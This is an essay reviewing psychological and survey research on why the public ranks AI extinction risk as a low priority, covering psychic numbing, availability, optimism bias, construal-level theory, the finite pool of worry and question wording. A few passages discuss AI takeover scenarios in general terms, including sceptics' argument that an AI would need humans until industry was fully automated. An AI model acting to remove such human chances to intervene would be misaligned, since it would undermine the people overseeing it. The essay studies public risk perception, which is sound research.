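In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 for filling in an unrelated survey, then handed them a letter inviting them to give some of it to the charity Save the Children. Some letters described Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who faced severe hunger, and included her photograph. Others gave statistics, such as the number of children affected by food shortages in Malawi (more than three million). Among people who read only the letter, those who read about Rokia gave $2.83 on average, compared with $1.17 for those who read the statistics.

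In a later experiment with 159 people, a letter about a starving girl named Rokia raised an average of $2.38 per person, and a letter with only statistics about millions of starving people raised $1.14. A letter with both raised $1.43, so adding the statistics to Rokia's story reduced the average donation by about 40%.

The researchers also tried telling people about the inconsistency before asking for money. This made giving more consistent, but mainly because gifts to Rokia fell to $1.36. Gifts to the statistical victims barely changed, at $1.26.

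The two letters differed in far more than the number of victims, although many writers cite these results as evidence that compassion collapses. The letter about Rokia included her name, age and face, while the other described a fall in maize production. Donors might also reasonably think that $5 can help one girl but do nothing about a famine, a possibility that Small and colleagues raise. To address this, they had people either do sums or describe their feelings before reading the letter. People who did sums gave less to Rokia than people who described their feelings, but neither task changed gifts to the statistical victims. Doing sums about moving objects shouldn't affect how useful $5 seems, so this result favours an explanation based on feeling.

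Two studies that Slovic describes come closer to isolating the effect of number. Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked Israelis to contribute to treatment for either one sick child or a group of eight, and said in both cases that the treatment would cost 1.5 million shekels. The single child received more. But when other participants had to choose between one child and the remaining seven, 69% chose the seven. In a Swedish study that was still unpublished when Slovic wrote, students gave less to Rokia and a boy called Moussa together than other students gave to either child alone. These were small early experiments, and they do not establish whether such findings hold up in larger ones.

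### How numbers lose their force

Slovic's explanation is that attention and mental images produce feeling, feeling gives information its meaning, and meaning moves people to act. A number on a page evokes no image, so it doesn't produce the feeling that would lead people to act. A group evokes only a weak image, because people see a single person as a coherent whole and form a clearer impression of one person than of many.

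Some of the links have separate support. *Attentional mechanisms in the generation of sympathy* concludes that attention is one of the ingredients of sympathy. In the Swedish study, the correlation between students' feelings and the size of their gifts was 0.52 for each child alone and 0.19 for the pair. The first experiment by Small and colleagues fits the view less well. People who read about Rokia gave more than twice as much as people who read the statistics, but their ratings of how upset, sympathetic and touched they felt were not reliably higher. Feelings did correlate more strongly with gifts in Rokia's case, at 0.55 against 0.39 for the statistics, so people may have relied more on their feelings without having stronger ones, which would be a different mechanism from numbness.

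A rival account, published by the British Academy, proposes that people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they have come across, rather than through images and emotion. Most deadly events kill a few people and very few kill many. Raising a toll from two to 20 therefore moves it past a great many remembered events, while raising it from 200,000 to two million moves it past hardly any. This produces the same flattening curve, and it also predicts that people in countries used to mass deaths will react differently from people in Britain. A billion deaths would already be worse than anything people could compare them with, so extinction could scarcely seem any larger.

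### Numbing and AI extinction

None of these experiments was about AI, but the theory makes fairly clear predictions about it. A warning that AI could kill eight billion people should move an audience little more than a warning that it could kill eight million. The story of one father who lost his savings to a voice-cloning scam should move them more than either warning, because it has a victim, a scene and a sum of money. Adding the extinction figure to the father's story might even weaken the response to him, as the famine statistics weakened the response to Rokia.

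This view also seems to fit the priority gap. Someone can believe that extinction is possible and tell a pollster so, yet feel nothing that would lead them to vote or donate. Slovic quotes the journalist Samantha Power on bystanders to genocide who retreated to the "twilight between knowing and not knowing". He suggests using vivid images and personal stories to strengthen people's feelings about genocide, but concludes that moral feelings are not enough and that laws and institutions must compel a response. Someone who accepted that conclusion could support strict regulation of AI without being frightened of AI.

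The Quinnipiac polls fit this view less well. They suggest that people voice more concern for humanity than for themselves, whereas numbing would predict the opposite if voiced concern measured feeling. Defenders can reply that people can voice concern while feeling very little, but then opinion polls can hardly count against the theory.

Research on proportions even suggests the opposite. Slovic describes a study in which students gave more support to an airport-safety measure that would save 98% of 150 people than others gave to one that would save 150 people, because 98% is obviously a lot and 150 is hard to judge. Extinction would kill 100% of humanity, so if proportions evoke feeling where totals don't, it should be the one mass death that people find easy to feel. The same research suggests that people would be less impressed by measures to reduce the risk. A regulation that cut the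 chance of extinction from 10% to 9% would remove only a tenth of the danger, which people might see as too little to matter.

Nearly all these studies are also about helping strangers or birds. The students in Oregon were not at risk of cholera, and the donors in Pennsylvania were not at risk of starving. The researchers measured generosity or sympathy, and fear for one's own life may not change with numbers in the same way. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues did suggest that people would struggle to grasp the difference between 10,000 and a million deaths in a nuclear war, but they didn't test it.

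Anyone who reads about human extinction from AI is a potential victim of it, and people usually find their own lives more vivid than anyone else's. By Slovic's reasoning, that one life should arouse strong feeling even if the other eight billion add almost nothing. Numbing can therefore explain why a threat to everyone frightens people no more than a threat to themselves alone would, but not why people who think AI may kill everyone within their lifetimes would feel safe, unless they also fail to picture themselves among the dead.

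## The view that catastrophe seems remote, unlikely or someone else's problem

People who expect an AI catastrophe to happen after they die, or to harm only others, have no reason to picture themselves among the victims. Psychologists have described several habits of mind that could lead people to form such expectations mistakenly. Someone with these habits may be able to feel how terrible a billion deaths would be, yet stay calm because the deaths seem far in the future or fictional.

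This view and numbing lead to different predictions. Suppose two groups read about an AI catastrophe that kills a billion people. One group comes to believe it is a faint possibility for the year 2100, and the other that it will probably happen within five years. If people worry too little because catastrophe seems remote or unlikely, the second group should be far more worried, although the imagined death toll is the same. Numbing predicts that a higher toll would hardly add to the worry. Both predictions may be right, since a person can misjudge how near a disaster is and also fail to feel its size.

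### Judging by examples

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, people listened to a list of word pairs and then judged how often each pair had come up. They thought related pairs, such as "knife" and "fork", had come up more often than unrelated pairs, such as "head" and "fork", although both had come up equally often.

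People often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall examples of it. This works fairly well for burglaries and car crashes, but less well for an AI catastrophe, which has never happened. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, cite the argument that this habit, known as the availability heuristic, leads people to neglect new kinds of risk, and major catastrophes in general, because they are rare.

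Tversky and Kahneman thought that people judge how likely a unique event is by trying to think of a story that leads to it from the present. The event seems probable if a compelling story comes to mind, and impossible or very unlikely if no reasonable one does. Most people could explain how AI might take an accountant's job, but far fewer could explain, step by step, how a successor to today's chatbots might kill millions of people.

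Films have told stories of AI catastrophe for decades, so it is hard to know what availability (how easily an event comes to mind) predicts about people's sense of the risk. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that films such as *The Terminator* give audiences familiar reference points but also lead them to group an AI takeover with superhero villains. If a vivid film can make the danger seem either more likely or sillier, availability can explain almost any poll result. Researchers could test the explanation fairly by asking people how easily they can imagine an AI catastrophe and, separately, how likely they think it is.

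Trippenbach and colleagues rely on looser evidence. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. This fits the idea that people respond to dangers they have seen an example of. But search data can't show whether people think the danger is common or are just curious about the news.

### Other people's risks

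Neil Weinstein's 1980 research on unrealistic optimism dealt with misfortunes that have plenty of examples. As Ford (2026) summarizes the finding in *Substance or Spectacle?*, people rate their own chances of suffering bad events as below average in many areas of life, even after they learn the true average.

Most people, though not all, can have a below-average risk. If ten workers in a firm of 100 have a 91% chance of losing their jobs to AI and the other 90 have a 1% chance, the average risk is 10%, and the 90 would all be correct to say that theirs is lower. So when most people say their risk is below average, that does not prove that any of them are mistaken. Ford makes the same point about AI and jobs. Nobody can say how much of the gap between personal and societal worry is error, because workers' true risks are not yet observable.

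People cannot think of extinction as something that happens only to others, because everyone faces the same risk of it. They could think this way about a catastrophe that killed 80% of humanity, by imagining themselves in the other 20%. Disaster films told from the survivors' point of view give viewers practice at this.

Ford, an economist at a Washington think tank, looked for a way to study the gap between how people see AI's risks to others and to themselves without knowing the true risks. He used answers that about 5,100 employed Americans gave the Pew Research Center in December 2022. Over the next 20 years, 71% expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally, but 40% expected a major impact on themselves. He then compared frequent AI users with less frequent ones. If optimism is a fixed trait, the two groups should be equally likely to apply the general danger to themselves.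 If people reassure themselves by dwelling on AI's failures, frequent users should be less likely to do so, because they have seen more failures. If people merely lack a concrete idea of what AI could do to their own work, frequent users should be more likely to apply the danger to themselves.

The last prediction had the most support. Among light users, those who expected a major impact on workers generally were about 40 percentage points more likely than the rest to expect one on themselves. Among heavy users, the difference was about 50 points. This is evidence, though not very strong, against an optimism that experience cannot alter. A "major impact" can be a good one. Heavy users may also hold the jobs that AI will change most, and although Ford adjusted for industry, income and education, he did not adjust for occupation. More than a third of the sample counted as heavy users only weeks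 after ChatGPT's release, so many of them must have been thinking of something other than chatbots.

Survey questions with different time frames can also produce a gap that looks like optimism. In 2026, 79% of Americans told Gallup that AI would reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years. In Verasight's *About one in four Americans worry AI could take their job* (2026), 23% were concerned about AI taking their own job, but the question covered only one year.

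News coverage may widen the gap even when people aren't optimistic about their own risk. In 1984 Tom Tyler and Fay Lomax Cook found that media reports change people's judgements of the risk to society more than their judgements of the risk to themselves. Suppose a newspaper forecasts that AI will eliminate two million office jobs. A payroll clerk who reads it has good reason to worry about the country, but she has learned nothing about whether her own employer will buy the software. If AI news works like this, years of it could raise alarm about society while leaving people's expectations for themselves roughly unchanged.

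Tyler and Cook were not studying AI, and their finding applies more easily to job losses than to extinction. A forecast of two million lost jobs may not include the reader's, but a warning that AI could kill everyone includes the reader by definition. The finding could explain why people feel safe from extinction only if they took the warning to be about society without noticing that it also applies to them.

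The closely related third-person effect is the belief that harmful or persuasive messages influence other people more than oneself. Ford notes that dozens of studies have confirmed it since W. Phillips Davison described it in 1983. It could explain why a voter expects fake videos to fool his neighbours but not him. But it has little bearing on catastrophe, which doesn't depend on anyone being gullible.

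### Four kinds of distance

In *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010), Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman proposed that an event can be distant from a person in four ways: in time, in space, socially and in how hypothetical it is. An AI catastrophe can seem far away in all four. A pensioner may think it will come after she has died. A farmer may think of AI as something that happens in California. A nurse may worry about a catastrophe for her grandchildren's sake, and her brother may regard it as science fiction.

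According to the theory, people think about distant things more abstractly. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) give the example of a friend's wedding in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*. A year ahead, people think about love and well-dressed guests, but the day before, they think about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony. By the same logic, people would think of an AI catastrophe in 2090 as "the end of humanity", but if it were a month away, they would think about whether the taps would still work and where their children would be.

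Calderon and colleagues also ran the largest test of this claim and found little support for it. Researchers in 78 laboratories randomly assigned 11,775 people to think about near or distant situations, then measured how abstractly they thought about various actions. Thinking of locking a door as securing the house, for example, is more abstract than thinking of it as turning a key. In the original experiment on time, distance raised abstraction by 0.92 standard deviations, a large effect, but in the new one the increase was 0.08. For distance in space, the effect fell from 0.55 to 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero, and probability made no detectable difference either. Social distance lowered abstraction, contrary to the claim, but this effect disappeared once the researchers allowed for how pleasant the answers sounded.

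Another team reached a similar result using a different method. The *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), presented at the SIPS psychology conference in Budapest, repeated 20 randomly selected studies from the literature with samples two and a half times as large, and 19 of the studies failed to replicate.

These failures weaken the theory's account of how distance affects people more than the idea that distance matters. Calderon and colleagues tested whether distance makes people think abstractly, and deliberately did not test whether it changes what they do. An 80-year-old woman might worry less about 2090 than about next winter because she expects to be dead by 2090, which doesn't require her to think about it abstractly. But writers on AI can no longer assume that people are unmoved by a distant catastrophe because they think of it in abstract terms.

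### Three barriers to thinking about extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to build public demand for AI regulation, propose three further reasons why warnings about extinction fail to move people. All three come from research on other subjects.

The most general explanation is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they respond by defending their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. They may play down a message about death, avoid it or reject it. On this account, someone who changes the subject when told that AI will kill everyone may have understood the message well.

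Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate growth by repeated multiplication. Suppose the length of the tasks an AI system can finish starts at one hour and doubles every six months. After five years, or ten doublings, it can finish tasks of 1,024 hours. Someone who saw the first doubling add one hour, and expected each later half-year to add another, would predict 11 hours and find a forecast of dangerous AI within five years absurd. Trippenbach and colleagues cite evidence that even highly educated people who know about the bias are prone to it.

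The remaining barrier is the lack of personal reference points. People engage more readily with information they can connect to their own lives, and no one has experienced an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues give the example of swarms of tiny machines taking people apart molecule by molecule, which is hard to relate to everyday life.

The case for the first barrier, the fear of death, is the weakest, because some of the examples that Trippenbach and colleagues give count against it. The AI stories that they say moved the public most were about young people's suicides, which are stark reminders of death. They also acknowledge that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, influenced opinion and policy. They attribute this to the audience's familiarity with pictures of Hiroshima and to many viewers having lived through the Second World War. That may be so, but it would mean that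 personal reference points explain the film's influence and that the fear of death did not stop people from engaging.

Exponential growth bias explains less than its place on the list suggests. It can explain why people expect dangerous AI later than it will arrive, but only if they are extrapolating from past progress, and many people may never have tried. The research behind the third barrier, on the self-reference effect, is chiefly about memory. It found that people remember information better when they have related it to themselves, which doesn't imply that they fear a danger more when they do so. In the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, extinction did worst of all the themes, but the test cannot show whether any of the barriers was responsible, or which one.

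### The comparison with climate change

Climate change offers a better-studied case of a danger that everyone shares. Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues (2026), in *Climate Change in the American Mind*, report the latest round of a survey series that goes back to 2008. In April 2026 they asked 1,068 American adults how much global warming would harm various groups. These are the shares who expected a moderate amount of harm or a great deal:

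| Who will be harmed | Share of Americans |
|---|---|
| Future generations | 68% |
| Poor people around the world | 64% |
| Inhabitants of developing countries | 62% |
| Americans in general | 58% |
| Their local community | 51% |
| Their family | 49% |
| Themselves | 45% |

The figures fall steadily as the victims get closer to home, as one would expect if people see the danger as far from themselves. Part of this decline is probably accurate, though, because poor farmers in hot countries have fewer ways to protect themselves than most Americans do.

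The gap between the harm people expect for themselves and for future generations also depends on how much harm is counted. In a Verasight survey of March 2026, 51% expected at least moderate harm from climate change to themselves and about 65% expected it for future generations, a gap of about 14 points. The gap doubles among those who expect a great deal of harm, with 18% expecting it for themselves (Verasight, *Half of Americans expect personal harm from climate change*, 2026) and 46% for future generations (Verasight, *Nearly half of Americans say climate change will harm future generations*, 2026). People are apparently more willing to imagine being somewhat worse off than being among the worst hit.

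The pattern also appears outside the United States. *Meta-analytical evidence of a self–other discrepancy in climate change-related risk perceptions* (Bergquist, Sandlund and Bjälkebring) combined data from 70,337 people in 17 countries. Participants rated their own risk from climate change below other people's in 81 of 83 comparisons, by about half a standard deviation on average. The gap was larger when they compared themselves with their compatriots or humanity as a whole than with specific people, such as neighbours. Polls about AI usually use the broader kind of comparison.

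The two exceptions involved farmers in China and South Korea already affected by climate change, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Most people believe climate change primarily affects others*. Bergquist says the studies did not measure anyone's actual risk, so they cannot show whether a given person is too optimistic. Still, it would be odd if respondents in country after country really were safer than their compatriots.

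*The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) reviewed the research and found little evidence that seeing climate change as distant is a major barrier to action. Opinion polls showed that most people think it is happening now and close by. People who saw it as more distant did not necessarily do less about it, and making it seem closer did not reliably lead people to do more.

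This is compatible with the meta-analysis, because people can believe that climate change has reached their own country and still expect others to suffer more from it. In the survey by Leiserowitz and colleagues, 47% said that global warming was harming people in the United States "right now", and 46% said that they had felt its effects themselves. The review is stronger evidence against the idea that distance explains inaction. If making climate change feel closer doesn't reliably lead people to act, correcting their sense of when and where an AI catastrophe might happen could raise their worry without narrowing the priority gap.

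Climate change may also be easier to recognize as a threat than AI, because droughts and heatwaves are visible and the danger grows gradually. An AI catastrophe might come without such warning, so people could go on thinking of it as distant until very late.

### Nearness and AI

People tend to see the gravest AI dangers as distant. In *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a survey of the Swedish public, many respondents thought human-level AI and uncontrollable superintelligent AI were more than 20 years away. Earlier studies that Schubert and colleagues describe asked about human extinction from any cause. A slight majority of respondents did not expect it to happen, and most of those who did put it at least 500 years in the future.

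Extinction in 500 years would threaten nobody alive today, but a 30-year-old who expects uncontrollable AI in 25 years expects to face it at 55.

Some experts also see the risk as remote. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 42% of the AI experts surveyed agreed that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can, is "too far away to be worth worrying about". Yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 19% agreed with both statements. Both this survey and the Swedish one predate the advances of 2026, which may have led many people to expect such AI sooner.

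Distance in time is also the explanation that researchers have tested most directly on AI. Menon and Zhang's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) surveyed 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in a wide range of professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060 respectively, and a control group read no forecast. Reading any of the forecasts made people somewhat more concerned about unemployment, but the nearer dates did not generally raise concern more than 2060 did. None of the forecasts changed support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation.

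UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) found that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because participants found it more believable. This appears to contradict the view, which predicts most worry about 2026 and least about 2060. But the survey took place in March 2024, when a forecast for 2026 left less than three years for AI to take over the work of engineers, teachers and nurses. The forecasts also barely changed participants' estimates of when jobs would disappear. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to convince people that a danger is near than of how much they would worry if they were convinced. It also concerned jobs, which people may be slower to fear losing than their lives.

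A different experiment did make risks feel closer. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that helps people write a story about a policy failure, set in their own lives. In one study, with 1,007 participants, those who used it wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. In another, with 894, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites. Compared with reading an expert's story, writing a personal one made the risk feel closer by 0.36 standard deviations in the first study and 0.38 in the second.

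Support for action rose less consistently, by 0.54 standard deviations for satellite security but only 0.16 for science funding. The effect for science funding was too small to distinguish from zero when the comparison group had written about something unrelated. The researchers had expected a larger effect for satellites because the topic is less politically divisive. Neither story required participants to imagine their own deaths. A story about extinction would, and if terror management theory is right, that requirement might make the method backfire.

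On this view, people neglect catastrophic AI risk partly because they think it unlikely, so they should give it more priority when they come to think it more likely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard University and found this pattern. The median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe, if the development of advanced AI continues unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Support for treating the risk as a global priority also rose, to 96%. But the audience had chosen to attend, no comparison group heard a different talk, and the speakers may have made the catastrophe seem worse as well as more likely. Half the audience also put the probability at 50% or more before the event, so they were hardly neglecting the risk because they thought it unlikely.

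## The view that low priority is reasonable, or an effect of how surveys ask

Sceptics think it may be reasonable to give AI catastrophe low priority, rather than a mistake caused by its remoteness or by numbness to huge numbers. One person can do almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe, so it may be sensible to worry about one's own job instead. People can attend to only a few problems at once, and many doubt that AI could wipe out humanity. Polls may also create some of the alarm they record, by asking about a danger that many respondents had never considered.

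### What one vote is worth

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the American economist Anthony Downs argued that voters have good reason to know little about politics. Learning about an issue takes time, and one vote almost never decides an election, so the effort is almost never worthwhile. Economists call this rational ignorance. Mancur Olson described a similar problem for campaigns in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a large group wins something that benefits everyone in it, members who did nothing gain as much as those who did the work. Each member is tempted to leave the work to others, and the group may achieve nothing.

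Preventing extinction is an extreme case, because nobody can be left out of the benefit. Suppose that new rules would cut the chance of extinction this decade from 10% to 9%, and that a voter values this cut in her own risk of death at $100,000. Suppose also that the next election will decide whether the rules pass, and that her vote has one chance in ten million of deciding the election. If she thinks only of herself, her vote for the rules is worth

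$100,000 × 1/10,000,000 = $0.01

If an hour spent learning new software lowers a worker's chance of losing her $60,000 salary by one in a thousand, that hour is worth $60 to her. An hour spent finding out which candidate supports rules on catastrophic AI risk would be worth a cent at most.

The numbers are invented, but the selfish case for ignoring extinction would hold even if they changed a lot. It fails if she cares even a little about other people, because the rules would also protect some 340 million other Americans. If she gives each of their lives a thousandth of the weight she gives her own, her vote is worth about $3,400. Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan argued in 2007 that in a larger electorate each vote is less likely to matter, but more people benefit if it does, and that the two effects roughly cancel for a voter who cares even slightly about others.

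People's behaviour fits this mixed picture. More than 60% of eligible Americans voted in the presidential elections of 2020 and 2024, which pure self-interest can't explain. Campaigning fits Olson better. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed 1,858 UK residents in June 2020. Even during lockdown, 55% thought climate change was a bigger threat to the world's future than Covid-19, but only 3% said that they or a family member had taken part in the youth climate strikes. Widespread worry with little action is ordinary for a danger that everyone shares, so it needs no special explanation in the case of AI.

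Incentives are a much weaker explanation for why AI ranks below other public issues. A single vote doesn't change inflation or immigration either, yet voters name both as priorities. Naming AI to a pollster takes no effort, so someone who would rather leave the campaigning to others has no reason to omit it. Downs's argument can still explain part of the ranking, since people learn about prices just by shopping but have to make an effort to learn about the risk of extinction.

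### A limited supply of worry

The finite pool of worry is the hypothesis that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when they worry more about one danger, they worry less about others. Researchers first used it to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. On this view, a man who is behind on his rent and looking after a sick parent has little capacity left to worry about AI, and it would be odd to call that a bias.

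Some older findings fit the hypothesis. Concern about climate change fell during the recession that began in 2008. Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022), in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a 'finite pool of worry'*, also cite a study from Japan in which anxiety about nuclear accidents rose after the 2011 earthquake while anxiety about global warming and even food additives fell.

The pandemic was a better test because it gave whole populations a new worry within weeks. Evensen's team surveyed the same UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020. Three of four measures of how serious they thought climate change was showed no reliable change. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People did talk about climate change less, with the share of UK tweets containing the word "climate" falling from 0.145% to 0.064%.

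Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) found the same split between attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China, in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*. As Covid-19 took up more attention and caused more worry, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. The researchers, including Elke Weber, who had developed the original hypothesis, concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but that there is limited evidence for a finite pool of worry.

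Gregersen's team compared the answers of 7,998 people in Norway in January 2020 and January 2021, and found a small drop in worry about climate change, mainly among those born before 1980. But in a subsample of 2,065, the change was unrelated to how much people worried about catching the virus. Those who worried more about infection even tended to worry slightly more about the climate. The Norwegians were not very afraid of infection, though, so that fear may have been too weak to displace much worry about the climate.

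If people have limited attention rather than limited worry, they can remain worried about AI while thinking about something else, which would explain much of the priority gap. A pollster who asks voters for their top two issues is asking what is on their minds, and the question itself limits each voter to two answers. Attention can also affect which policies people support. In *Credible Threat*, an online experiment in the United States, people tended to favour policies against whichever danger they were focusing on, climate change or the coronavirus. *Credible Threat* interprets this as evidence of finite worry, but finite attention would produce the same result.

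### People who don't expect extinction

It is reasonable for people who think AI will almost certainly not destroy humanity to give that risk low priority. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue for that belief in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. The four AI researchers, one of them at Google, were responding to a May 2023 statement in which leading AI scientists and company heads called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority".

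Some who consider the low priority reasonable point out that when one species has wiped out another, it did so by competing for resources, hunting or changing the environment. In their view, AI does not compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity and chips. It can't hunt, and its effect on the climate is under human control. An AI clever enough to be dangerous would see that it needed people to keep it running. It could do without them only if mines, power stations, chip factories and shipping were all fully automated, and each step towards that would give people a chance to notice and intervene.

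The argument depends on people using those chances. Part of it also relies on how easily the AI of 2023 was fooled and how slowly robots were improving, so it is weaker now than when it was written.

Richards and his co-authors compare the fear of extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad, however unlikely. An infinite loss multiplied by any chance above zero is still infinite, so preventing extinction would always take priority over every other problem. They are right that this is a poor way to set priorities. But the case for worrying about AI doesn't depend on an infinite loss, because even a 1% chance of eight billion deaths is serious. The main disagreement is about whether the chance is anywhere near 1%, and someone who puts it at one in a billion can reasonably ignore it.

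They also argue that attention is finite, so talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as surveillance and disinformation. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, likewise want the debate to focus more on holding people accountable for AI and less on superintelligence. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such talk distracts the public in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity made participants think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. In one experiment, those who read the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but there was no such drop in a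 larger experiment.

Members of the public who reject the 2023 statement give simpler reasons. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports on a survey in which about 31% of respondents disagreed with the statement. Of those, 36% said other problems mattered more, often naming climate change. Another 23% did not believe AI would cause extinction, and 22% said it was not a threat yet. One wrote that Siri still couldn't take dictation reliably. Some seemed to object only to the comparison with nuclear war, and may well have supported milder measures.

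"Not yet" is the weakest of these reasons. It justifies waiting only if there will be enough time to act once the danger becomes obvious, and few of the quoted comments included any reason to think there will be. The claim that other problems matter more is harder to fault. Someone can think AI is dangerous and still believe that governments know more about how to cut emissions than about how to control a machine that hasn't been built.

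Doubt about the risk can't explain the priorities of people who don't doubt it. Earlier research described by Rethink Priorities found that Americans' most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, but the median was around 15%. In the survey that Jain reported, 27% of registered voters thought extinction likely, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. Even if all of the 6% came from the 27%, more than three-quarters of those who thought extinction likely left AI out of their top two.

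People can also think that extinction probably won't happen and still consider preventing it a priority. Before the Harvard talk described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 57% of the audience put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 40% or more, while 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. So at least 36% agreed even though they put the chance below 40%. However, the audience was unusual, and agreeing with the statement didn't commit them to doing anything.

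### How far the wording moves the answer

The number of people who appear alarmed about AI depends heavily on the survey question. People asked how concerned they are about AI causing human extinction may answer based on how likely it seems or how terrible it would be. Someone who thinks it nearly impossible can therefore honestly answer "somewhat concerned". Asking people to choose the most likely causes of extinction removes that ambiguity and makes them compare AI with other dangers.

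YouGov asked 1,000 American adults in April 2023 how concerned they were about each of nine causes. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let 1,128 choose up to three likely causes from a list. These are the results for the causes that appeared, in nearly the same words, in both:

| Cause of extinction | Concerned (2023) | Among the three likeliest (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 66% | 55% |
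| Climate change | 52% | 34% |
| Pandemic | 53% | 26% |
| Asteroid | 37% | 22% |
| AI | 46% | 16% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 2% |

Nearly every figure was bound to fall because people could choose only three causes. But nuclear war lost about a sixth of its share, while AI lost two-thirds and fell below asteroids. The polls were more than two years apart, but AI became more prominent in that time, so the gap is unlikely to explain AI's drop. A quarter of Americans say they are concerned about an alien invasion wiping out humanity, so some of the concern about AI must be equally shallow.

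The 2023 poll also suggests that merely mentioning a possible cause of extinction creates some of the concern about it. Before the poll named any cause, 43% of respondents were concerned about the end of the human race. Afterwards, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it, though nobody can coherently be more concerned about extinction by one cause than about extinction by any cause.

The share falls further when people have to think of AI for themselves. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause extinction in the next 100 years. It estimated that 9% of the public would name AI, compared with about 17% who had picked it from YouGov's list. Climate change, by contrast, rose from 38% to 58%, partly because people filled in all three spaces, whereas YouGov's respondents typically ticked two boxes. Rethink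 Priorities suggests that people either don't think of AI until someone mentions it, or think of it but worry about looking silly.

People give a similar impression when they speak freely. For *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), Slingshot Strategies recorded 1,087 American adults answering questions aloud between 23 March and 3 April. When asked how they felt about AI, 33% gave answers that the firm classed as "concerned but mixed", the largest group. The most common worries were a lack of regulation, job losses, and misinformation. A few people said that even the builders of AI didn't seem to feel in control of it, which comes close to the fear of losing control.

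The firm's key findings don't include how many people brought up extinction or catastrophe unprompted, so there is no equivalent of the British 9%. They show only that catastrophe was not among the most common worries. Interviewers later raised existential risk themselves, quoting Elon Musk's warnings and asking whether people trusted him to manage the danger, so we can infer little from the answers about what people would have mentioned on their own. The firm had no obvious motive to play down catastrophe. According to Slingshot Strategies' *The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute*, it managed the launch and media strategy of a think tank that wants rules against catastrophic AI risk.

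Experts' answers also depend on the question format. In a survey of AI researchers, half put the chance of AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment at 5% or more. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because he thought the questions promoted the idea of an existential threat. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* asked more than 4,000 researchers the open question "What worries you most about AI?", and their answers did not emphasize existential threat.

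At the other extreme, in an October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov poll described in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% of American adults called it likely that AI would destroy humanity. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% said they were concerned about a threat to human survival. The 6% of voters who rank AI among their top two issues look very inconsistent next to that 73%, but hardly so next to 9% or 16%. This is the strongest version of the measurement argument, because choosing a different survey figure removes most of the priority gap without any appeal to psychology.

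People who rank a danger low in a survey, or don't mention it, may still believe in it and think it is large. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction this century at 20% from nuclear war, 15% from a pandemic, 12% from climate change and 10% from AI. If a survey asked for her top three risks, she would leave out AI, although she thinks it has a one in ten chance of killing everyone.

Some changes in how surveys ask also make little difference to the results. Before the nine-cause poll, YouGov asked 20,810 adults about AI and extinction straight after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". After feedback, it moved that question after the ones about extinction for the nine-cause poll, and added questions about other dangers. The share concerned about AI was 46% both times. Support for a six-month pause in some AI development likewise stayed between 57% and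 61% whether the question included no arguments, arguments from one side or arguments from both.

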